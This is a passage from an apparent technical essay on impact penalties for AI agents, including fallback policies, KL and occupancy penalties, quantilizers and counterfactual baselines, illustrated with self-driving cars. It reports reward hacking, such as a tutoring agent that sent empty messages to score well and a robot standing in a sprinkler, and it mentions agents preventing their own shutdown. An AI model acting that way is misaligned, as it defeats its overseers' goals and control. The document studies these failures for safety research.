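With the fallback in both places, stopping incurs no penalty and driving on incurs almost none. The car would stay in its lane for λ up to 34. This also avoids the problem of the jump without a landing, since the simulated car can finish a lane change, or safely abandon it, before it stops. A fixed fallback also keeps the penalty for a given action the same throughout training, unlike rollouts under the agent's current policy.

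The second version also handles short lapses sensibly. If the car lets go for a tenth of a second and could still brake to a safe stop afterwards, the two branches end up in almost the same place, so the penalty is small. The penalty becomes large when letting go any longer would make a safe stop impossible.

The robot that goes out for groceries is a similar case. In Lindner and colleagues' version, wind through the open front door may knock over a vase. Suppose the fallback is to close the door and wait. Opening the door adds little penalty, because the fallback would soon shut it, and closing it adds none. Walking off with the door open adds a small penalty at every step, roughly 0.09 if a gust has a 1% chance of coming in each step and a broken vase would take 9 points from an auxiliary goal. The robot now has a reason to close the door before it leaves, which it didn't have under the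 stepwise no-op.

### Where the policy comes from

An expert can write the fallback policy as a rule, such as "signal, slow down, move right when there is room, stop". Engineers can read the rule and test it before the agent has learned anything. This works best where safe behavior can be described briefly.

Recordings of human behavior include habits that nobody would think to write down, such as leaving a cyclist extra room on a windy day. But they have few examples of the situations where a fallback matters most. Hours of ordinary driving contain few burst tires, and almost nothing about what to do after the software itself does something unusual.

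A reference policy based on human driving must also specify which humans. A draft global regulation for automated vehicles requires them to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association of carmakers, objected that this defines no baseline for comparison and no way to verify that a vehicle has met it. Carmakers have an interest in how strict the rules are, but the objection is fair and applies to impact penalties too. Someone has to choose the drivers and the recordings before "competent and careful" can specify an action in a given situation, such as a wet bend.

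The third candidate is the controller that the new agent replaces. It already gives an action in every state, and there is a record of how it has performed in use. A very cautious agent would drive like the old controller, which is convenient for a software update. But the record covers only the situations that the old controller encountered. A new agent that corners faster will reach states where nobody knows how the old controller performs.

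Unlike a stopping rule, human drivers and old controllers keep driving, so their behavior is safe only while the cameras and the software that reads the road keep working. A designer could use the old controller as the reference in familiar states and a controlled stop everywhere else, though someone would then have to decide which states count as familiar.

### Minimal risk conditions

Carmakers have had to deal with fallbacks in practice, because an automated car sometimes cannot finish its trip. They use the term "minimal risk condition" from J3016, the engineering society SAE's standard vocabulary for automated driving. According to the definition quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), this is a condition to which a user or the automated system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not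 be completed".

Definitions of a minimal risk condition have differed in how much safety they require. The first version of BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is as low as possible. Five months later, the second version described a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, which is easier to meet and to check.

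Regulators have begun to build on the idea. A United Nations forum adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The parallel global regulation, which refers to a careful human driver, binds a country only after that country has put it through its own procedures, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

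The UN rules require manufacturers to have audited safety management over the whole life of the system, prove that it poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it once it is on the road (UN News, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarizes proposed guidance, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition (the UN's term is "mitigated risk condition") but not how it gets there or what the end state is. Under the guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

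An impact penalty requires a particular maneuver to compare with the agent's action. The engineering evidence shows that manufacturers can write fallbacks and outsiders can audit them, but it comes from a machine with a natural resting state and an industry that can spend years on the problem. A household robot also has a resting state, but an agent halfway through negotiating a contract may not.

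The definition also involves an easily missed choice that affects the penalty. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the attainable minimal risk condition, which the automated system can reach given its own limits, from the expected one, which it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. J3016 defines the attainable condition, though people often mean the expected one. Suppose a car's software handles lane changes badly, so it can only stop where it is. If the attainable condition is the reference, stopping in a live lane has no penalty, and a manufacturer gets an easier reference by building a worse system. If the expected condition is the reference, the car is compared with one that stops on the shoulder. Stopping in the lane then has a penalty, as it should, but the agent may have no action with zero penalty.

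### Backup controllers

Control engineers use fallbacks more directly. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unverified controller runs the machine while a simpler, verified one stands by as a backup. A monitor predicts where each command would lead and checks whether the backup could still bring the machine to safety from there. If so, the command goes through; otherwise, the backup takes over.

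Suppose the backup policy brakes at 6 meters per second squared, which stops a car going 100 km/h in about 64 meters. In fog with 50 meters of visibility, the monitor would reject any command that took the car above about 88 km/h, without needing a separate rule for fog.

The monitor always leaves at least one command available. If the backup can stop the car safely from the current state, its first command leads to a state from which it can finish the same stop. This holds at every step as long as the backup's model of the car and the road is right, so the car always stays in states from which it can stop safely.

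Krakovna and colleagues mention earlier approaches to side effects that keep a safe region within the agent's reach. They object that safe regions tend to be specific to one task and need a lot of human input. The objection also applies to a fallback policy in an impact penalty. But people specify one policy instead of listing everything the agent might damage, and the same controlled stop works for many different trips.

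A robot with a backup controller still needs an impact penalty. If the robot walks into a vase and breaks it but can still stop, the controller's monitor does not intervene. The penalty discourages this because the vase would have stayed intact if the robot had followed the fallback policy.

### Harm that the fallback also does

The fallback has zero penalty, like any reference action, so the penalty protects the coffee only if the fallback doesn't spill it. We can add a third auxiliary goal to the lane example, worth 4 while the cup is full and 0 once the coffee has spilled. The car can keep its lane smoothly or roughly, and the fallback can be an emergency stop, which spills the coffee, or a gentle stop, which doesn't.

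| Fallback | Smooth driving, all changes count | Rough driving, all changes count | Smooth driving, only losses count | Rough driving, only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle stop | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |

If the reference is an emergency stop and the penalty counts all changes, the car scores better by spilling the coffee, even if rough driving gains it nothing else. The emergency stop would spill the coffee, so a full cup is an improvement on the fallback, and AUP penalizes improvements. Counting only losses, as Tong and colleagues do, removes the reason to spill, but it also leaves rough driving unpenalized. Only a gentler fallback ranks smooth driving above rough driving.

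Counting only losses also brings back the off-switch problem if the fallback stops the agent, because an agent that prevents itself from being stopped can attain more than one that stops, and the penalty ignores gains. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every change, however, can hold back improvements that people want.

The fallback can also harm other people. A car that stops in a live lane delays everyone behind it, and a truck may run into it. With λ above 3.4, the car in the first table would stop this way at the first opportunity on an ordinary trip. Drafts of the UN rules also leave out some of these harms. Manufacturers have to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary, but SAE pointed out in April, in *ADS* (2026), that the text did not require them to report a stop in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic during the maneuver.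 SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) also proposed that automated driving features should aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules when they leave the conditions they were designed for. The designer of an impact penalty likewise has to examine how the fallback affects others before making it the only action the agent can take without a penalty.

A fallback can also do too much. Suppose designers model it on a careful employee who removes anything valuable from a moving belt. On the sushi belt of Krakovna and colleagues, the fallback then takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it, and an agent that leaves the dish alone gets a penalty for letting him eat it. The reference policy has reintroduced interference. It seems best to limit the fallback to winding down the agent's own activity, which includes closing doors the agent opened but not removing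 sushi from the belt.

### Keeping the fallback available

A braking policy that is safe on an empty road can be deadly in front of a truck. Suppose the car cuts in so closely that the truck would hit it if the car braked. With the rollout version of the penalty and γ = 0.9, the rollout values for cutting in and then braking are 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45 and 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.25. If the car had braked before cutting in, the values would have been 9 and 8. The penalty for cutting in is 14.3, or 0.84 after dividing by the scale, so the rollouts discourage the agent from losing its safe fallback.

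They do so only once. If the car cuts in anyway, perhaps for a large task reward, then from that point on the reference is a collision.

| Action in front of the truck | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Brake and be hit | 0 |
| Stay close | 1.7 |
| Pull ahead to a safe distance | 16.1 |

The scale has also shrunk to 1. If braking now earns no task reward and each of the other actions earns 1, the car scores highest at λ = 0.67 by braking and letting the truck hit it. The fallback worked well a second earlier, but it now has the same fault as the no-op.

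One remedy is to use the backup controller's monitor to forbid any action that would make the fallback unsafe. The car then cannot cut in, however large the reward. This rule is less strict than the one that forbade the omelette, since a cook can break eggs and still stop safely. If the fallback includes obeying the off-switch, the rule also forbids disabling the switch, which makes it easier to count only losses elsewhere.

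The rule cannot help when something other than the agent's actions removes the fallback. The truck may close in from behind while the car does nothing unusual, or the agent may take over a car that is already in trouble. If the designer guards against everything other drivers could do, hardly any state in dense traffic qualifies as safe, and the car stays parked. So the designer has to assume limits on what other drivers are likely to do, and the guarantee holds only while they stay within those limits.

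A more flexible fallback makes such states rarer. In front of the truck, it would pull ahead first and brake once there was room. China's new standard for automated driving, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires some of this flexibility. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the system must be able to change lanes during the fallback maneuver if the person who should take over fails to do so. Each such branch makes the fallback safer but also longer and harder to verify, which is a drawback because backup controllers are trusted for their simplicity.

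The agent also has to complete any stop the fallback begins. Because an impact penalty is applied to each step separately, the agent can begin to stop and then change course halfway. Overman and Bayati's rule makes this more likely because it lowers λ after every harmless step. If a car starts to pull over when λ is just above the threshold, λ could drop below it a moment later and the car could swing back into its lane. Designers can prevent this by making the agent continue any stop it has started until the car is stationary or the fallback selects a different action.

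## Penalising departure from a reference policy's behaviour

The penalties described so far measure the difference between the outcomes of the agent's action and those of a reference. A designer can instead penalise the agent for choosing actions with different probabilities from a reference policy. This requires no null action or auxiliary goals, only a policy whose probabilities the designer can calculate or estimate. As λ grows, the agent imitates that policy more closely, including its flaws.

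### The KL penalty

The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, the divergence in state $s$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if both policies give every action the same probability, and infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the reference never takes. The controlled stop from the previous section is therefore unsuitable as a reference, because it always brakes, and keeping the lane even once would make the penalty infinite. The reference has to give some probability to everything the agent may reasonably do, as a record of many human drivers does.

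Suppose that in some bend drivers keep the lane 94.9% of the time, brake 5% of the time and release the controls 0.1% of the time. For a single decision, the policy with the highest expected reward minus λ times the divergence is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\lambda}$$

With the task rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 from the lane example and λ = 0.67, the car keeps its lane 96.2% of the time, brakes 3.8% of the time and lets go 0.02% of the time. A higher λ moves these figures back towards the drivers' figures, whereas with the no-op as the reference, a higher λ made the car crash. The protection is weaker if the reward is wrong. If a faulty sensor gave a reward of 5 for letting go, the car would let go 28% of the time.

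The KL penalty is standard in fine-tuning language models. Developers first train a model to predict text and to copy examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning to raise its score on a reward model trained on human ratings. The score only approximates what people want, so they subtract a KL penalty for departing from an earlier version of the model. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes this as common practice and gives the model after supervised fine-tuning as the typical reference. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all leading language models of the time had a penalty of this kind.

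### Ten times the danger for 0.014 nats

A small divergence can hide a large increase in danger. Suppose the reference leaves the road with probability 0.001 per decision and the new policy with probability 0.01. The divergence is

$$0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.001} + 0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.0230 - 0.0090 = 0.014$$

At λ = 0.67, this lowers the car's reward per decision by less than 0.01, although the car is ten times as likely to leave the road. Over 100 decisions, the chance of leaving the road rises from 9.5% to 63%.

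The divergence is small because it weights each action by how often the new policy takes it, and the new policy still stays on the road 99% of the time. The rarer a dangerous act is, the less the divergence grows when its frequency is multiplied by a given factor. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines what happens when the errors in a reward are occasionally enormous. Suppose one output in a million receives a mistaken reward of a million. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 nats to the divergence, but raises its contribution to the average reward from 1 to 1,000. Capping the reward would prevent this.

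Small divergences also add up over a long task. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers consider the total over a whole conversation, not the average per token (a word or part of a word). With a total of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference would do in only one of about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) conversations.

They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written dialogue with a student simulated by the language model Mixtral. The agent's reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and Mixtral was also the reference policy. With a budget of 20 nats for a dialogue of 256 tokens, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student sent empty replies back, each of which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages used up much of the budget, but later ones used little of it because Mixtral assigns a high probability to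 a silent dialogue staying silent.

GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons, and to that of the 10-nat agents in 85%. These figures come from only three trained agents per budget and one automated judge, but the silence is plain from the transcripts.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this. The agent stayed close to a model that imitates people, not to the people themselves. A good predictor gives some probability to acts that its data don't rule out, even if the people it learned from would never do them, and a reward-seeking agent can exploit that probability. Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each act the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the imitator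 asks a human for help with whatever probability remains. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Total variation distance, for example, is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one policy into the other. A limit of 0.01 on it would let the agent give 1% probability to an act that the reference never performs, whereas any finite KL limit would rule that act out.

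### How often the agent visits each state

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a policy in a diabetes care simulation that gave slightly less insulin than its reference policy at each step. Its action probabilities stayed close to the reference's, but the patient's typical glucose level moved far outside the healthy range. Comparing actions did not reveal this, because each dose was nearly normal for the glucose level at that moment.

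They therefore compare how often each policy visits each state. Let $P_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The occupancy measure of its policy $\pi$ is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big(P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \dots\big)$$

The bracket adds up the expected visits, with later visits counting for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancies sum to 1. Counting visits to a state regardless of the action taken gives its state occupancy, the share of discounted time the agent spends there.

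With γ = 0.99, suppose the car's behavior could change in either of two ways. It could sound the horn with probability 0.01 per decision instead of 0.001, with the sound lasting one time step. Or it could leave the road with probability 0.01 per decision instead of 0.001 and stay wrecked permanently.

| Change | Average KL between actions | State occupancy of horn or wreck | KL between state occupancies |
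|---|---|---|---|
| Sounding the horn | 0.014 | Rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.014 |
| Leaving the road | 0.007 | Rises from 9% to 50% | 0.55 |

The action measure scores leaving the road as a smaller change than sounding the horn, because a wrecked car makes no further decisions that could differ from the reference policy's. The occupancy measure scores leaving the road about forty times higher than sounding the horn, because the car spends much more of its time wrecked.

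Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the chi-squared divergence to KL:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_0}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence rises faster than KL when the agent often visits states that the reference rarely visits. Between the state occupancies in the table, it is about 0.08 for the horn and 2.02 for the wreck. It also limits the time the agent can spend in any bad state. An inequality in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) implies that the agent's share of time there is at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,p_0}$, where $p_0$ is the reference's share. For the wreck, this bound is 52%, just above the true 50%.

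### Rewards that are right only in familiar states

The argument for an occupancy penalty starts from the observation that designers usually reward a measurable proxy that correlates with what they want in ordinary conditions. In a traffic simulation, high average speeds correlate with short commutes as long as the automated cars drive like people. But an agent that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway move freely and cars on the ramps never arrive.

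Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They say an agent that optimizes such a proxy is "reward hacking" if it gets less true reward than the reference policy.

They prove a limit on how far this can go. Let $\tilde G$ be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the reference and $G$ its gain in true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference. Then

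$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The agent must not enter states that the reference policy never enters, or take actions in a state that the reference never takes there. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 with a $\chi^2$ of 1.44 means the true reward rises by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may fall. In some environments no policy can raise the bound above zero, even though better policies than the reference exist.

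Penalties on action probabilities cannot provide such a guarantee. For almost any such penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which a policy improves the penalised score while lowering the true reward.

They tested both kinds of penalty on five tasks: traffic control, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin dosing, training a chatbot, and a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. Occupancies can't be calculated exactly in large environments, so they trained a second neural network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate how much the occupancies differed.

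The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on state-action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
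| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the worst results in every task. The occupancy penalty made the most difference for insulin, where the penalty on actions did not improve on the reference. In the pandemic task, both agents stayed close to the reference and far from what training on the true reward achieved. Like the gridworld tests of 2018, these results show each penalty at its best, because the table uses the λ with the highest true reward. The form of the penalty also matters. In traffic, a $\chi^2$ penalty on states alone scored −2.18, worse than the KL penalty on actions.

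For the chatbot, comparing occupancies and comparing actions give the same penalty. The task is one prompt and one answer, so the agent's choices can't affect which states it meets later. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ when developers train language models over several turns of conversation or with tools, since earlier actions then affect later states.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

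Later work uses the occupancy penalty as a baseline. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst reward function that still has the required correlation with the proxy. Across five environments, their agents did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. They also point out that the correlation does not limit how bad a state can be if the reference policy never visits it.

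*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an agent in the tomato gridworld did not hack the reward when its training began from the reference policy, so the experiment had to start from random weights to produce the problem. Starting from the reference policy can therefore restrain an agent even without a penalty.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this approach more skeptically in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In four gridworlds, they compared three policies: a safe reference, one that hacked the reward, and one trained on the true reward. They then checked whether any λ would rank the true-reward policy first. In one gridworld, where a switch makes rocks appear more valuable than diamonds, no λ did so in any of ten runs. In the other three, such a λ existed in 0% to 60%, 0% to 30%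 and 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the divergence and on how the policies chose their actions.

Suppose the reference policy earns an observed reward of 10, a genuine improvement earns 14 and a hack earns 30, with divergences from the reference of 0, 2 and 4. The improvement scores higher than the reference only if $14 - 2\lambda > 10$, so the penalty weight λ must be below 2. It scores higher than the hack only if $14 - 2\lambda > 30 - 4\lambda$, so λ must be above 8. No λ meets both conditions. If the hack's divergence were 12 instead of 4, any λ between 1.6 and 2 would work. The penalty can therefore separate a good innovation from a bad one only if the bad one diverges much more from the reference.

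Opryshko and colleagues ranked ready-made policies without training any under the penalty, so training might have found a good compromise that their test missed. They were also promoting a rival method. Still, the calculation holds for any environment, and the failures included the tomato gridworld, even though Laidlaw and colleagues had succeeded in a version of it with a different reference policy.

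### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the departure from a reference in another way. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a notice from the research institute where she worked, introduces it with an agent that has to win money on the stock market and does not care whether it causes a crash. An agent that maximizes profit will cause one if that pays best. A quantilizer chooses differently:

1. Take the plans that a reference policy might produce, such as those of human traders, with their probabilities.
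2. Rank them by expected profit.
3. Keep the best ones, up to a total probability of $q$.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

With $q = 0.01$, the agent acts like a trader on one of her best days in a hundred.

The safety argument takes two lines. Step 3 removes some plans, and step 4 multiplies the probability of the rest by $1/q$, so no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, the expected cost under the quantilizer's distribution $\pi_q$ is therefore

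$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

The bound holds for every such cost at once, including costs nobody thought to write down. It also limits rare disasters more tightly than a KL limit does. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, from its reference, and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise that probability to about 20%.

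But the bound may be too weak to help. Suppose one human trading plan in a million crashes the market, and crashing it is so profitable that every such plan ranks near the top. The quantilizer then crashes the market as often as the bound allows. The table assumes 250 independent plans per system per year.

| $q$ | Chance of a crash per plan | Per year, one system | Per year, 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
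| 1 (plain imitation) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 22% | Nearly 100% |

The bound is even weaker if the reference policy is careless. If the driver leaves the road in 9.5% of 100-decision stretches, an agent that quantilizes the driver's behaviour with $q = 0.1$ could do so in up to 95% of them. The designer also has to apply the method to whole plans, because quantilizing each decision separately compounds the factor. With $q = 0.5$, the factor doubles at each decision and exceeds a million after twenty.

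### Impact or unusualness

All these methods measure how unusual the agent's behaviour is under the reference policy. Suppose a delivery robot's reference policy takes the service elevator on one trip in a thousand and scrapes a door frame on every second trip. If a new policy always takes the elevator, its divergence is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. If it scrapes the frame on every trip, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.7 nats. The penalty for the harmless change is ten times the penalty for the harmful one, and there is no penalty for scraping the frame on half of all trips, because the reference policy does the same. AUP with an ordinary no-op would penalise each new scrape, but would penalise taking the elevator very little.

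With continuous controls, the penalty also depends on how much the reference policy's actions vary. If both policies steer with normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, and their average angles differ by $\delta$, the divergence is $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$. Steering half a degree wider adds 0.125 nats to the penalty if $\sigma$ is one degree and 12.5 nats if $\sigma$ is a tenth of a degree, though the car takes almost the same path. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that a reference policy learned from demonstrations can have far too little variance in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, which makes the divergence extremely large there.

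Occupancy penalties come closer to measuring impact, because a lasting change takes up more of the agent's time than a brief one. But they don't distinguish good lasting changes from bad ones. If the car pulled into a rest area and stayed there, with the same probabilities as in the crash example, the divergence would again be 0.55.

The best argument for these penalties is that departing from the reference policy is a reasonable warning sign when that policy is safe. If the reference never causes a disaster, any behaviour that does cause one must differ from it somewhere, whether or not anyone foresaw the disaster. However, the agent is also penalised for every harmless departure. That is acceptable for a chatbot whose earlier version already answers well, but much less so for an agent meant to find a treatment that no doctor has tried.

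A reference policy that is safe at the scale on which people have observed it may be unsafe at a larger scale. A trader who sells when prices fall does little harm, and a program that copies her exactly has zero divergence from her policy. But if ten thousand copies of the program all sell in the same minute, they could crash the market, even though each copy still has zero divergence.

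## Comparing with a world in which the system was never deployed

An impact penalty can also measure results instead of behaviour, comparing them with what would have happened without the system. If ten thousand trading programs crashed a market, they would incur a penalty even if each sale was ordinary, provided the comparison world contained none of the programs. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) develops this idea for a very powerful AI with a carelessly chosen goal, such as making paperclips.

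Their AI maximises $u - \lambda I$, where $u$ is its score on the task and $I$ is its impact on the world. (They write μ for λ and $R$ for $I$.) The task score has an upper limit that the AI can approach fairly easily, so it can't gain enough to justify an enormous impact.

### A switch that might fail

Let $X$ be the event that a start signal reaches the AI and switches it on, and $\neg X$ the event that something blocks the signal and the AI stays off. The penalty measures how far the world we would expect given $X$ differs from the one we would expect given $\neg X$. If the AI were certain to start, $\neg X$ would have probability zero and the expectation given $\neg X$ would be undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore send the signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of interrupting it. A tiny chance is enough because a conditional probability does not depend on how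 likely the condition is, provided it is possible, so the AI can still be almost certain to start.

The gas also makes the failure uninformative. Normally, an AI project's failure to start would be evidence that the money had run out or a war had begun. A random wire fault isn't evidence of such events, so the two worlds should differ only through the AI.

This approach fails if the fault is too unlikely. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, warned in a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015) that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a billion, and the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone has cut the wire. Given that the signal failed, sabotage is then a thousand times as likely as the gas, so in the comparison world someone has almost certainly cut the wire. If the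 gas blocks one signal in a thousand, sabotage accounts for only about 0.1% of failures.

A causal comparison would avoid the problem by stipulating that the signal fails while leaving the probability of sabotage unchanged. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* distinguishes this from an "evidential" comparison, which is ordinary conditioning. Armstrong and Levinstein use the evidential comparison for simplicity, but mention that the causal one may be preferable.

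They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't tell whether it is on. Otherwise the mere news that it exists would count as impact.

### Probabilities instead of histories

Every action changes the world slightly, and weather and other chaotic processes amplify the difference. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. If we compared only this history with the one in which the AI was never deployed, we would count the change of government as the AI's impact. But the AI could not have predicted this, and if Alice's chance of winning was 50% with or without the AI, the difference in probability is zero. An AI that ran a campaign and raised her chance to 90% would have an impact of 0.4.

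Probabilities alone are not enough, because a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it. Every fully described world is therefore impossible either given $X$ or given $\neg X$, so the two distributions don't overlap and the KL divergence between them is infinite.

Armstrong and Levinstein get round this by describing worlds only through a long list of coarse features, a method they call "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $v$ is one combination of values for all the features, the penalty could be

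$$I = \max_v \big|P(v \mid X) - P(v \mid \neg X)\big|$$

The AI only estimates the probabilities of the features, so nobody has to measure the features themselves. The list can't include the AI's own electricity use, which reveals whether the AI is on, but it can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some feature. An AI that already controlled the world could set every feature to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control.

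The features still have to reflect what people care about. Naiff and Goel retell Armstrong's argument about an AI that calculates its actions will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial compared with that shift.

The formula, which Armstrong and Levinstein offer as one possibility, can also give a large change a tiny penalty when the list of features is long. With 100 independent features, each equally likely to be on or off, any one combination has a probability of $2^{-100}$. If the AI takes control of 50 features and fixes them permanently, each combination that remains possible has a probability of $2^{-50}$, so the penalty is about one in a quadrillion.

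Adding up the differences over all combinations would catch this, but the sum is too sensitive to small changes. With a billion features, moving the probability of each one from 50% to 50.01% would bring the sum close to its maximum. It seems better to compare the features one at a time and take the largest shift, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. That misses changes in how features are correlated, such as two banks that used to fail independently and now fail at the same time.

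Naiff and Goel's restatement also takes the largest difference in any feature, but it measures that difference between the actual state and a randomly drawn baseline state, then averages over the draws. For a feature that behaves like a coin toss, that average is at least 0.5 even if the AI changed nothing, so chaotic noise again adds to the penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein discuss undetectability as another measure of impact. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. The AI would estimate the share of the evidence available fifty years later that an ideal reasoner would need to tell whether the AI had been turned on. That share falls as the impact grows, so their formula would have to be reversed before it could serve as a penalty.

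### The car taken over from a driver

The inaction baseline failed for a car that the agent takes over from a human. If we compare instead with a world where the switch failed, the human keeps driving and we don't need to define a null action.

Suppose that 94.9% of drivers get round the bend without stopping, 5% stop safely and 0.1% leave the road. The two features are whether the car gets round without stopping and whether it stays undamaged. The penalty is the larger of the changes in the two features' probabilities, and the task rewards are the same as in the earlier lane example.

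| Action | Gets round | Undamaged | Penalty | Score at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver (comparison) | 94.9% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Keep lane | 100% | 100% | 0.051 | 0.97 |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.16 |
| Release the controls | 0% | 0% | 0.999 | −0.67 |

With this baseline, crashing has the largest penalty, and the car keeps its lane at any λ. Lindner and colleagues note in passing that a world without the system differs slightly from one where the system is present but inactive, because its presence alone can have effects. The difference is slight for a cleaning robot, but for this car the choice between the two baselines determines whether it crashes.

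With a very high λ, an agent of this kind reproduces whatever would have happened without it. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a case in which a human in the box would answer if the AI stayed off, which gives the AI a reason to imitate a human perfectly. They also write that a very large λ makes the AI do nothing, but that is true only where nothing depends on the AI.

The designer has to place the switch before the machine depends on the software. If the signal could fail while a self-driving car was halfway round a bend with nobody at the wheel, the car would crash in the comparison world. If the designer places the switch at the start of the journey, the car never leaves the garage in the comparison world, which is safe, but then the whole trip counts as impact.

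### Rivals and second attempts

Suppose there is a 90% chance that a competitor would have deployed a similar trading system and crashed the market anyway. A system that is certain to crash the market then raises the probability of a crash by only 0.1, so its penalty is a tenth of what it would be without the competitor.

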